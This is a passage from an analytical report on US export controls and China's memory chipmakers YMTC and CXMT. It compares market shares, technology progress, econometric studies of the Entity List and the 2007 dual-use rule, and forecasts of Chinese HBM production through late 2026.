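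Foreign customers pulled back immediately. TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) reported that an American smartphone brand had put off buying from YMTC and PC makers had stopped testing its drives. TrendForce cut its forecast for YMTC's 2023 output growth, measured in bits, from 60% to 18%, and then forecast a 7% decline. It thought YMTC might have to leave the 3D NAND market by 2024.

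YMTC stayed in the market, and its revenue rose from 18.7 billion yuan in 2023 to 45.2 billion in 2024 and 63.2 billion in 2025, according to Nordqvist's *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (2026). The company lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023, more than its revenue, but the global memory market was in a slump that year. Write-downs on unsold stock came to about 11.4 billion yuan, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026). US controls may have added to the loss, but they can't explain most of it.

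Market share is a better measure because a slump or boom affects YMTC's rivals too.

| Period | YMTC's share of the world NAND market | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Under 1% | TechInsights |
| 2023 | Over 5% | TechInsights |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Under 5% | TechInsights |
| Mid-2025 | 7% to 10% | Unnamed research firms |
| First quarter of 2026 | 13% (revenue) | Counterpoint |
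| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% to 16.5% (shipments) | Counterpoint, as two outlets report it |

The TechInsights figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's premier memory-maker YMTC struggles amid chokehold of US sanctions*, show growth that stalled and then slightly reversed. M Report's *China’s YMTC Rises in Consumer NAND Market, Driving Global Memory Industry Shakeup* gives the higher range for 2025 and cites an estimate that YMTC sold 11.8 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) of memory in the second quarter.

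The higher range looks more likely. $1.6 billion would be less than 5% of the market only if the world bought more than $32 billion of NAND that quarter. Global sales did reach $46 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but by then YMTC's average price was 2.7 times its 2025 level. At 2025 prices, the same sales would have been worth about $17 billion, and YMTC's share would have been nearly 10%. TechInsights may have used a different measure. Its evidence therefore only weakly supports an actual fall in YMTC's share.

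The evidence of trouble inside the plant is stronger. Foreign toolmakers stopped servicing their machines in Wuhan, so YMTC had to install, calibrate and repair equipment itself. TechInsights expected new generations to take longer to reach mass production because research engineers would have to spend time adjusting production tools. It also found that the installed machines were ageing and that Chinese replacements performed considerably worse.

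YMTC also lost its technical lead. The table uses the layer counts that 虎嗅网 gives, plus SemiAnalysis's figure for Micron in 2022.

| | YMTC | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232 | 236 (samples) | 238 (before mass production) | 232 |
| August 2026 | 267 | 286 | 321 | 276 |
| Increase | 15% | 21% | 35% | 19% |

YMTC more than tripled its layer count in the three years before the controls and increased it by 15% in the four years after. Much of that slowdown was industry-wide, since Samsung and Micron added only about 20%. YMTC's layer count grew slightly more slowly than theirs and much more slowly than SK Hynix's.

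These counts are approximate. Other sources give 294 layers for YMTC's latest generation. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC moves to break free of U.S. sanctions* says 232 of them are active, meaning they store data. If the 2022 figure also counted only active layers, YMTC has added no active layers since the controls.

### YMTC's recovery

By August 2026, YMTC could process about 200,000 wafers a month, according to IT之家's *国产NAND龙头长江存储冲刺科创板，IPO审核状态变更为已受理* (2026), and it had entered the top three by shipments for the first time. In 2025 it had reportedly aimed to double its share to 15% by late 2026, and it reached that target early if the higher of the two Counterpoint figures is right.

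Chinese tools account for some of this progress. YMTC set up a production line with domestic machines, and 虎嗅网 argues that this helped both YMTC, which needed machines that could etch deeper holes, and Chinese toolmakers, which needed a working plant where they could prove their machines. The toolmaker AMEC has since booked record orders, according to *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (Chen, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix have begun testing Chinese tools because their own plants in China may lose the exemptions that let them import American ones.

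YMTC spent 96.4 billion yuan on plants, equipment and other long-term assets between the start of 2023 and March 2026. It is unclear how much of its equipment is Chinese. If its plants still depend mainly on foreign machines bought before the cut-off, or bought later from outside the United States, YMTC would be much weaker evidence that denying China equipment helps it.

YMTC also benefited when its rivals cut output and investment in 2025 because NAND prices were low. YMTC kept expanding, so it had more to sell when AI data centres pushed prices up. Its profit of 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 was more than twice its profit for all of 2025, but nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Revenue was three times the 2025 quarterly average and prices were 2.7 times as high, so YMTC sold only about 9% more memory.

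A reader's comment on the newsletter ChinaTalk makes a more direct version of the acceleration argument. The commenter says the sanctions made Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba Cloud approve YMTC's products early, and their orders gave YMTC the volume to cut its costs. This is plausible, and YMTC does rely on a few big buyers. Its five largest customers provided 54% of revenue in early 2026, according to 财经杂志's *长存控股闯关IPO*. But if early approval was the main cause of YMTC's gains in market share, they should have come soon after the US added it to the Entity List. The clearest gains came two or three years later, when its rivals had cut back.

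TrendForce's original forecast gives a crude idea of where YMTC might have been without the controls. Suppose YMTC had 5% of the market in 2023, and its output then grew by 60% a year while the world's grew by 20%. Its share would have risen by a third each year, to about 12% in 2026. The actual figure was slightly higher, at 13% to 16.5%. This benchmark may be too low because the 5% starting point already includes a year of controls, or too high because few companies keep up 60% growth for long. At most, it suggests that YMTC seems to have recovered much of the volume it lost. That is a worse result for the tool ban than TrendForce expected, but it falls far short of proving that the controls sped up YMTC's growth.

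The damage to YMTC's customer base has lasted longer. 虎嗅网 reports that Counterpoint ranks YMTC third by shipments but only fifth by revenue, because it sells too little in the most valuable markets. In its prospectus, YMTC uses TrendForce data to claim third place on both measures for the first quarter of 2026, though 财经杂志 cautions that the companies behind the top two are close together. YMTC had almost no server sales in 2024, but Counterpoint expects servers to bring in nearly 39% of its revenue by 2028.

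### CXMT's borrowed start

CXMT also began in 2016, but it entered a much older business. Its founder, Zhu Yiming, owned a successful chip design company but had no process for making DRAM. Wang and colleagues trace CXMT's technology mainly to Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT's leaders have said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In December 2019, CXMT licensed a large set of DRAM patents from Polaris, a Canadian-owned firm that had bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications.

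The most valuable part was a cell design called the buried wordline, which puts the gate of each cell's transistor in a trench instead of running it across the surface. This shrinks the cell's area by a quarter, from 8F² to 6F². All three leading DRAM makers use the same basic design today.

CXMT hired people who knew how to get a good yield, which it could not learn from documents. Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had led early-stage development at Qimonda, became a consultant. Ping Er-xuan joined after working at Micron, SanDisk and the American toolmaker Applied Materials. Dozens of Korean engineers have reportedly worked at CXMT, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

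CXMT launched its first mainstream product, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, in 2019. In early 2025 TechInsights found CXMT's DDR5 on the market for the first time, in memory modules from the Chinese brand Gloway. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* put CXMT three years behind the leaders.

That was just in time, because a DRAM maker can move to a new standard late but can't delay for long. DDR4 fell from 64% of the market for this type of memory in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while DDR5 rose from 32% to 71%, according to prospectus figures in Liao, *CXMT IPO*.

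CXMT can make current products with an old manufacturing process. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* puts its manufacturing at least three generations behind. Yet its LPDDR5X, a type of DRAM for phones, matches the top speed of the leaders' mainstream flagship products, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*. In August 2026, CXMT was among the first suppliers of the next standard, LPDDR6, for a flagship phone, China Daily's *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026) reported. The old process fits fewer bits on each wafer, so it costs CXMT more to offer customers the same speed. In 2023, its production costs were more than twice its revenue.

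### Different treatment under the controls

The United States treated the two companies alike until the end of 2022, apart from the block on EUV machines, which affects DRAM but not NAND.

| Date | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No significant controls | No access to EUV |
| October 2022 | Limits on tools for 128 or more layers; Unverified List | Limits on tools for DRAM at 18 nanometres or less |
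| December 2022 | Entity List | Not listed |
| December 2024 | XMC, its HBM subsidiary, added to the Entity List | Tighter definition of advanced DRAM; limits on tools for HBM; not listed |
| 2026 | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies |

CXMT got below 18 nanometres despite the 2022 limit on DRAM tools. TechInsights classed the process behind CXMT's DDR5 as 16 nanometres, according to *Notes on CXMT and YMTC Production and Plans*, a digest on an investors' forum. The rule depended on what a plant was making, which is hard to check once a tool has arrived. CXMT's capacity grew from about 120,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 265,000 at the end of 2025.

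DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* reports that both companies are back on the Pentagon's list. That list mainly limits business with the US military and does not require suppliers to get export licences. CXMT is still not on the Entity List. AppleMagazine cites a Reuters report that Washington has held off adding it and more than 100 other Chinese firms that officials had flagged as security risks.

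### Why CXMT's market share jumped

CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint data in China Daily's *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three* (2026). The combined share of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron fell from 94% to 87%. Chen reports that CXMT's share slipped to 9% in the third quarter of 2026.

Most of the increase in CXMT's revenue share seems to have come from price. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT shipped 9% of the world's DRAM bits in 2025 but earned only about 5% of the four largest makers' revenue. They expect its share of bits to reach 12% in 2027. With a revenue share of 10%, CXMT therefore now earns roughly as much per bit as the average maker, after years of earning much less.

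CXMT could raise its prices because the leading memory makers had moved capacity to HBM and server memory, which left phone makers short of chips. By early 2026 CXMT charged only 5% to 10% less than the leaders. A trader in Shenzhen told Yicai that some CXMT products cost more than Samsung's, but expected this to last only as long as the shortage.

The 10% figure is thus poor evidence for either side of the dispute, because export controls did not cause the shortage, and the shortage would probably have raised CXMT's revenue share under any US policy. CXMT's ability to ship 9% of the world's bits is more informative, and it built the capacity to do so largely with foreign machines.

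### Which company gained faster

Until 2022 YMTC was clearly ahead of CXMT, having matched the best NAND in the world while CXMT was still working towards DDR5. After 2022 YMTC fell somewhat behind in technology, while CXMT kept moving to new generations and entered the market with current products. CXMT's revenue also grew nearly sevenfold between 2023 and 2025, while YMTC's grew a little over threefold.

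The companies' order changed when the controls began to treat them differently, and CXMT, which kept more foreign tools, did better. This supports the case for the tool ban, but the evidence is weaker because YMTC was already at the frontier. CXMT was years behind and could still copy much of what others had done, while YMTC had to solve problems that Samsung and SK Hynix were solving at the same time.

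In absolute terms, YMTC remains closer to the NAND leaders than CXMT is to the DRAM leaders. In the first quarter of 2026, YMTC had 13% of global NAND revenue and CXMT had 8% of global DRAM revenue. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) divides these shares by China's roughly 30% share of world memory purchases to get self-sufficiency rates of about 43% for NAND and 26% for DRAM. The calculation assumes that everything the two companies sell stays in China. This is nearly true of CXMT, which made only 3% of its 2025 revenue outside the mainland and Hong Kong.

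YMTC already had the higher rate before the controls, so its higher rate under harsher controls supports the critics less than it appears to. NAND was also the easier product for a latecomer. Once manufacturers began stacking cells, success depended less on lithography, where China is weakest, and more on etching, deposition and bonding. Each increase in stack height also created new engineering problems for every manufacturer, including the leaders.

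Both YMTC and CXMT had patient state owners and a huge home market. Chen Gang of the National University of Singapore's East Asian Institute told Fortune that government support and China's capital market let them expand much faster than foreign peers (*CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready*, 2026). That support helps explain why YMTC survived losses that might have closed a private company, but it can't explain the difference between the two companies, because CXMT had it too.

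YMTC was delayed by perhaps two or three years, then recovered strongly. It may benefit China more through other companies, because the machines that toolmakers proved in Wuhan can go to other plants, including CXMT's. *China memory catch-up broadens* (Li, 2026) reports that YMTC is approaching SK Hynix's share of NAND revenue and already has a more advanced mix of layer counts across its output, although SK Hynix's best chip has more layers. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies is less optimistic about both Chinese companies and told Chen that the remaining technology gap is "hard to close".

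### How far this carries over to HBM

CXMT's history is more relevant, since HBM starts with DRAM wafers. But ordinary DRAM let CXMT learn in stages. Its early chips were worse and cheaper, and makers of budget phones could use them. DDR and LPDDR are industry standards, so a customer could test CXMT's chips and substitute them for Samsung's.

HBM offers fewer such steps. An HBM stack shares a package with an expensive processor, and a defective stack can ruin the whole package. Each chip designer therefore has to test a supplier's HBM with its own processor, and repeat much of the work when either changes. CXMT also has to master stacking the dies as well as making them. ChinaTalk estimates that HBM becomes more profitable than ordinary DRAM only when the yield for its vertical connections reaches about 60%, and cites estimates that CXMT would not pass 40% before the end of 2026.

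The leading memory makers also behave differently in HBM. They left room for CXMT in phone memory by moving capacity to other products, including HBM. CXMT would have little chance of selling older HBM against them abroad, though the product ban protects it from them inside China. Neither company had that kind of protection during its earlier catch-up, so their records can't show how much it helps.

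YMTC's experience with bonding may help China make HBM, because its method resembles the hybrid bonding that taller HBM stacks will probably need. Tom's Hardware's *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production* relays a report that YMTC was preparing to make DRAM and exploring a partnership with CXMT on HBM.

YMTC's wafer bonding does not transfer directly to HBM, though. YMTC joins two whole wafers, so a good die sometimes lands on a bad one. If 85% of the dies on each wafer work, 72% of the pairs have two good dies. With eight wafers, only 27% of the stacks would have eight good dies. HBM makers avoid this by testing the dies first and stacking only the good ones. This requires handling and aligning thousands of thin dies individually, which YMTC gets less practice at by bonding whole wafers.

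YMTC's record is a better guide to what might happen if Washington put CXMT on the Entity List. CXMT would probably lose some suppliers and foreign customers quickly, struggle for a few years to maintain its equipment, and buy more from Chinese toolmakers. Its recovery would probably be harder than YMTC's, because DRAM depends more on lithography than NAND does.

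## Statistical studies of earlier US export controls

YMTC and CXMT are only two companies, and too much else differed between them to isolate the effect of US export controls. Economists have studied this effect in larger samples, ranging from about 150 to more than 10,000 Chinese firms. When Washington restricted particular goods, Chinese firms that had imported them did more research, and Chinese suppliers of those goods filed more patents on them. Companies on the Entity List shrank, but results differ on whether they innovated more or less.

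### How difference-in-differences works

Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the United States put the company on the Entity List in 2019. It rose by 70% between 2015 and 2018, or about 19% a year. It then rose by 59%, or about 12% a year, from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead, because a critic of the controls could credit them with the 59% increase without accounting for the faster growth before the listing.

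The slowdown doesn't prove that the listing held Huawei back, because its budget might have grown more slowly anyway. To find out, economists need similar companies that the controls left alone. They then use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change at affected firms − change at comparison firms

Suppose average research spending rises from 100 to 150 at affected firms and from 80 to 110 at comparison firms. The estimated effect of the controls is the difference between the two increases, 50 − 30 = 20. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, but the estimate is right only if spending at the affected firms would also have risen by 30 without the controls. Nobody can observe that, so economists check whether the two groups followed similar paths before the controls, and they often pick comparison firms that resemble the affected ones in size, research or past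 patents.

Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be put on the Entity List. Such firms might have outperformed others even without the controls, which would make the controls appear to stimulate firms more than they did.

The method also misses any effect that both groups share. If export controls frighten Beijing into funding the whole chip industry, research may rise just as much at the comparison firms, and subtracting one group's increase from the other's would cancel out the effect. Critics think this kind of national mobilisation is a large part of what the controls caused, so even a well-designed study could find no effect when the critics are right.

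### The 2007 rule on dual-use goods

In June 2007, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. After public comments and a review, officials had cut the number of product categories covered from 77 in the draft rule to 59.

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products among the 18 that were dropped. The data cover about 10,000 firms from 2000 to 2013 and combine customs records, government surveys and patent applications. The table shows how importers of controlled products changed relative to the comparison firms.

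| Outcome at affected importers | Change |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States (value) | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries (value) | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on applications | +30.4% |
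| Sales | −3.4% |
| Capital | −5.7% |

The affected firms lost access to goods that they could not fully replace from other countries, and they did more research. The extra research began soon after the rule and lasted at least six years. Their sales and capital still fell slightly over that period, so the research did not fully make up for the lost goods.

These percentage changes are small in absolute terms. The average firm filed only about 0.24 patent applications a year before 2007, so a 41.3% increase means roughly one extra application per firm every ten years. The extra applications are probably not just copies of foreign inventions, since the number of granted patents also rose and Chinese law bars patents on technology already known abroad.

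Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods. When they matched each affected firm to a similar comparison firm, the patent results held up, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. With a third method, which needed a much smaller sample, the increase in total patents was no longer significant either. Only the increase in patents related to the controlled goods, the result most relevant to whether China develops its own substitutes, held up with every method.

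The 18 dropped products are a better comparison group than most, but officials did not choose them at random. They considered how useful each product was to the military, how much of it the United States exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. If Beijing was already putting more money into technology with military uses, affected firms might have increased their research even without the rule. This is less of a concern because the two groups' research and patenting followed similar trends before 2007.

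Liu and colleagues studied 1,321 Chinese firms that made the controlled goods and sold to the affected importers, comparing them with 677 suppliers of the dropped products. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, but from a baseline of only 0.02 per firm per year, so the increase was about one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. The suppliers' research spending and total patents did not change significantly, so they seem to have redirected their research towards the controlled goods without doing much more of it.

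The data behind this result may miss firms that tried to make a substitute and failed. The researchers identified suppliers from tax invoices that began only in 2014, seven years after the rule, and by then a failed firm might no longer have been selling to those importers. The same problem affects the comparison suppliers, but probably less, because their customers could still buy the American product and had less need for a new Chinese source.

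### What happened to firms on the Entity List

Unlike the 2007 rule, which restricted goods, the Entity List restricts companies. Most Chinese companies on it face a policy of refusing licences by default. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the accounts of 149 listed Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024. Relative to similar firms, their revenue fell by 58%, their total assets by 36% and their employment by 33%, averaged over the five years after listing. The fall in revenue was 35% in the first year and grew after that. Revenue seems to have dropped faster at electronics and computer companies than at others.

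Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on the firms' solvency and concluded that the controls shrink companies, on average, without driving them out of business. The evidence that companies stay in business is weak, because the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing and so omits any that closed sooner. The average effect on surviving firms may also be a poor guide to the effect on a big memory maker. The average firm in the sample had revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing, less than 4% of YMTC's revenue in 2023, and YMTC's revenue rose after it was added to the list.

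Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that Entity Listing raised research intensity at publicly traded Chinese manufacturers by 16.58% in the following year. They attribute this to government subsidies, changes in inventories and a greater willingness to take risks. But the firms' innovation output did not increase, and may have fallen.

Research intensity is research spending divided by a measure of the company's size, so it also rises when the company shrinks. If a firm spends 10% of its revenue on research and then loses 58% of its revenue, the same research budget becomes 24% of revenue.

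Hayakawa and Yang therefore looked at research spending itself, using data on publicly traded manufacturing and information technology firms from 2015 to 2022. They found no significant change in research spending in the year of listing or the year after. Total assets fell by about 6% in their main analysis, but the fall was not significant in a second one. They suggest that earlier studies may have found higher research intensity only because assets fell.

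That probably isn't the whole explanation, because a 6% fall in assets raises the ratio of research to assets by just over 6%, well short of 16.58%. Hu and colleagues also found an increase in research spending itself, although Hayakawa and Yang object that this estimate did not correct for Washington's choice of targets. Their own study could understate a real effect, because they counted every publicly traded company in a listed firm's corporate group as sanctioned, including some that the restrictions did not legally cover.

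Government subsidies to the affected firms rose by about 23% in the year of listing. The increase was significant for companies whose licence applications faced near-automatic refusal, while those whose applications officials judged case by case built up inventories instead. Research spending did not rise measurably, so the extra subsidies may have sustained existing projects. This casts some doubt on the argument that controls speed up Chinese innovation by attracting public money.

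### Do sanctioned firms invent less?

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, World Bank, 2024) compared firms that the US added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 with firms that had similar patent histories. The sanctioned firms filed 9.9% fewer patents. The fall was 14.0% when patents were weighted by how often later inventors cited them, so their average quality seems to have fallen too.

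The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Sanctioned firms without such partners, if anything, filed more patents. Companies with the largest patent collections in their industries had smaller declines. These patterns suggest that the listing hurt innovation mainly by cutting firms off from knowledge and colleagues, which take longer to replace than parts.

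American companies may also have shared less knowledge in restricted fields. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that patent applications from the United States to the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% in these fields relative to others, while Chinese applicants' filings there did not fall significantly. These filings are a fairly weak measure of shared knowledge, because Chinese engineers can still read a patent that an American company files only in the United States.

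*Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, an early draft by Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about sanctioned firms. It found that companies on the Entity List filed more patents, as did other Chinese companies that imported the same restricted products. Hayakawa and Yang mention two more studies, by Anwar and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues, that found increases in research intensity or patents.

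Chinese suppliers did better in all the studies that looked at them. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that Chinese suppliers' share prices rose around the time the US added a customer to the Entity List, while American suppliers' prices fell. Investors apparently expected the Chinese firms to take over some of the American suppliers' business. The Chinese suppliers then did more research, filed more patents and earned higher profits.

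Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern using patent citations. Chinese firms filed somewhat more patents in upstream fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields build on, and fewer in fields that build on the sanctioned ones. Counting theirs and the 2007 study, three studies have found more patenting upstream of the restrictions, though they defined "upstream" in different ways. I am more confident in this result than in any single estimate for the sanctioned firms.

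### Why the findings conflict

The studies measured different firms and different stages of innovation.

| Study | Restriction | Who or what changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Goods, 2007 | Importers' research spending | +49.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Goods, 2007 | Suppliers' related patents | +361% from a tiny base |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | Sanctioned firms' revenue | −58% |
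| Hu and colleagues | Entity List | Sanctioned firms' research intensity | +16.58% |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List | Sanctioned firms' research spending | No significant change |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Sanctioned firms' patents | −9.9% |
| Liu, Ruan and Zheng | Entity List | Patents of sanctioned firms, rivals and suppliers | Increase |

A company that loses access to a few goods knows what it has to replace and keeps most of the resources to do so. Being put on the Entity List can also cut it off from software, spare parts, American research partners and customers who fear being listed next. A listed company may be just as eager to innovate but have less money and knowledge to do so. Its Chinese suppliers gain orders and avoid most of the damage, which probably explains why the results for suppliers are more consistent.

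Research money and staff are inputs to innovation, patents are an early output, and products that work and sell come later. Hu and colleagues found that firms did more research relative to their size but did not innovate more, perhaps because their engineers spent their time recreating things the firms used to buy.

Some studies conflict even though they measured the same thing. Cao and colleagues counted patents at firms on the Entity List, as did Liu, Ruan and Zheng, but they got opposite results. The results may differ partly because the studies covered different firms and years. The World Bank sample included only companies that had patented in at least three years, and its main analysis left out firms listed after 2019, when much of the list's expansion took place.

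The two studies also have conflicting results for firms that Washington did not list. Cao and colleagues found that Chinese firms in the same technology fields filed fewer patents, while Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that firms importing the same products filed more. If either finding is right, the controls affected unlisted firms too, and comparing a sanctioned chipmaker with an unsanctioned one would understate the effect, whether positive or negative.

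### How much of this applies to HBM?

The 2007 study is the most useful for HBM because it separates firms that lost foreign goods from firms that could make substitutes. Huawei is like the importers under the product ban, with CXMT as the domestic supplier, while under the tool ban CXMT is the importer and Chinese toolmakers are the suppliers. The study suggests that CXMT would file more HBM patents, Chinese toolmakers would file more patents on restricted tools, and Huawei would broaden its research. Huawei's use of ordinary DRAM in place of HBM fits that last prediction.

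CXMT, itself a supplier, has therefore lost inputs of its own. This was probably much less of a problem for the typical supplier in the 2007 study, because the rule covered only military uses of a limited set of goods.

The 2007 rule was also much milder. A Chinese firm could in principle still buy the controlled goods for civilian use, or buy them from another country. Total imports fell by a little over half, so many firms still had foreign products to use and study while they developed their own. The December 2024 rule left Chinese firms far fewer options for HBM, since it covers the Korean producers too. A harsher ban gives Chinese firms more reason to innovate but fewer means to do it, and we can't tell from the 2007 results which effect matters more for HBM.

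State ownership may also affect how firms respond. In the 2007 study, the increase in innovation came mainly from firms that the state did not own, but the study included very few state-owned firms and could easily have missed a response from them. Hu and colleagues found a stronger increase in research intensity at state-owned firms, and a poster for *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports that state-owned firms led the gains among rivals and suppliers. CXMT doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is run by a private founder but depended for years on state investors. I don't think its state backing is a good reason to expect a weaker response.

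The World Bank's results may overstate the harm to CXMT. The company took much of its foreign know-how from Qimonda's documents and from Korean engineers, so losing American co-inventors should hurt it less than it hurt the firms in that study. But CXMT also used the knowledge of American toolmakers' service engineers every day, and patent counts would not measure what it lost when they left.

Research on tariffs offers some evidence about how gaining or losing customers affects innovation. *The Impact of the Trade War* (Ma and Ma, 2024) found that tariffs on Chinese exports reduced research spending and patenting in China. If losing customers discourages innovation, giving CXMT captive customers could encourage it. However, the paper found no significant effect from China's tariffs on American imports, which gave Chinese producers some protection at home. A tariff is far weaker than a ban,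 so this is only mild evidence against the idea that protection will help CXMT.

Protection seems to have worked in an older case, the blockade that disrupted France's trade during the Napoleonic Wars. French producers adopted mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry, according to research by the economist Réka Juhász that Liu and colleagues cite. The blockade resembles the product ban more than the tool ban, and a cotton mill is much easier to equip than a DRAM plant.

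Patents are a poor substitute for data on memory production. CXMT could patent a better way to bond dies, and most of its stacks could still be defective. The share of stacks that work depends on thousands of small adjustments, many of which companies keep secret rather than patent. Even if the 361% increase applied exactly to Chinese HBM patents, there would be no way to convert it into stacks per month or an earlier date for HBM3E.

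None of these studies has data on HBM, and most of their data end before the December 2024 rule. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) covers that rule, but it counts how often software developers copied code repositories on GitHub, which provides no evidence about memory.

A difference-in-differences study of Chinese HBM may never be possible, because China has one main HBM developer, CXMT, and no similar company unaffected by the controls. SK Hynix and Micron are not suitable comparisons, because the controls changed their sales too and they were already making HBM in volume when CXMT was starting. To estimate what CXMT would have produced without the controls, analysts have to rely on earlier forecasts and on the company's stock of machines and yields.

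## Forecasts, outcomes and a worked estimate of the net effect

In January 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that CXMT could begin shipping HBM3E by the middle of 2025. That December, Ray Wang estimated that the company was six to eight years behind the leaders in HBM. CXMT appears to have started mass-producing HBM3E in November 2026, more than a year later than SemiAnalysis had thought possible but years sooner than Wang's estimate implied. Both critics and defenders of the controls can therefore cite a forecast that supports their view.

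### Forecasts from 2024 to early 2026

By spring 2025 Wang had changed his mind and thought CXMT was only about four years behind. He expected it to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026. He also cited a forecast by the Seoul brokerage Hyundai Motor Securities that CXMT would mass-produce HBM3E in 2027, which would shrink the gap to three years. He considered HBM3E in 2026 unlikely, and wrote in ChinaTalk that it would shock the memory industry and policymakers.

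CXMT can't have made up two to four years in the few months between Wang's estimates, so most of the change must have come from better information. Wang based the first estimate on a comparison of the past HBM roadmaps of CXMT and its three rivals. By the second, he had reports of what CXMT was developing, and analysts at a Shanghai trade fair in March 2025 had said that Chinese firms were aiming mainly for HBM3E.

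Wang also gave a commercial reason why CXMT decided to skip HBM2E. Most Chinese AI chips already used that generation, so few customers would still want it by the time CXMT's version was ready. Nvidia had sold more than a million H20 processors with HBM3 or better in China, and Chinese designers needed similar memory to compete.

Most later forecasts expected Chinese HBM3 production in 2026. DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and planned large-scale production for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* reported the same plan but described the samples as surprising, because Huawei had said its Ascend 950 chips would use proprietary memory.

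### What CXMT had made by December 2026

CXMT missed the HBM3 target. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a ZDNet Korea report that the company had not yet placed any orders for mass production. An industry source praised CXMT's technical progress but said the schedule kept slipping and mass production in 2026 was unlikely.

Instead, the next news was a report by The Information, at the end of August 2026, that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip design company, T-Head, were testing it with their processors, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). If the tests went well, they could use it in products as early as 2027, when CXMT also planned to expand production.

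The Tom's Hardware article *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called the August output "risk production", meaning early batches made before the product and process have passed all their tests, so the final product may still differ. In October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

One of Reuters' sources said that in testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E. Under the industry standard, HBM3E can move up to 9.6 gigabits a second over each of its 1,024 data connections, or about 1.2 terabytes a second per stack. Standard HBM3 reaches 6.4 gigabits a second per connection, or about 0.8 terabytes a second per stack. CXMT has not published its specifications, so it is unclear where between the two its product falls.

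On 5 December the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that CXMT had begun mass production in November, according to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). The bank based this on its own checks and put the yield at about 40%. That is higher than the 20% to 30% that Reuters' sources gave in October, and higher than the 10% to 20% that Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly managed when they started making HBM3E in 2024.

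Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put CXMT's yield at only about 25%, according to *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026). The banks may have measured different things. Nomura's figure covers units that passed final testing, while Morgan Stanley's 40% may cover only the DRAM dies. In that case, if 70% of units survive stacking, as Wang and colleagues assumed for HBM3, the overall yield would be 28%, close to Nomura's figure.

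"Mass production" probably still means small volumes. Downing found no Chinese company producing HBM in volume in late November, and a line that had started that month would have shipped very little by then. CXMT's packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year, so the company presumably stacked its November output on a smaller line or at another company.

### Huawei's own designs

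CXMT is developing standard HBM3E, and JCET, a Chinese packaging company, also has an HBM3E design. JCET's design aims for 960 gigabytes a second per stack, but the company can't manufacture the memory itself, according to Wccftech.

Huawei will present a custom HBM design at a major chip conference in February 2027. 王 (2026) reports in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* that the design has five layers and 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. With twice the connections, a stack can match HBM4's bandwidth while each connection runs at half the speed, which would suit a country that can't make the fastest base dies.

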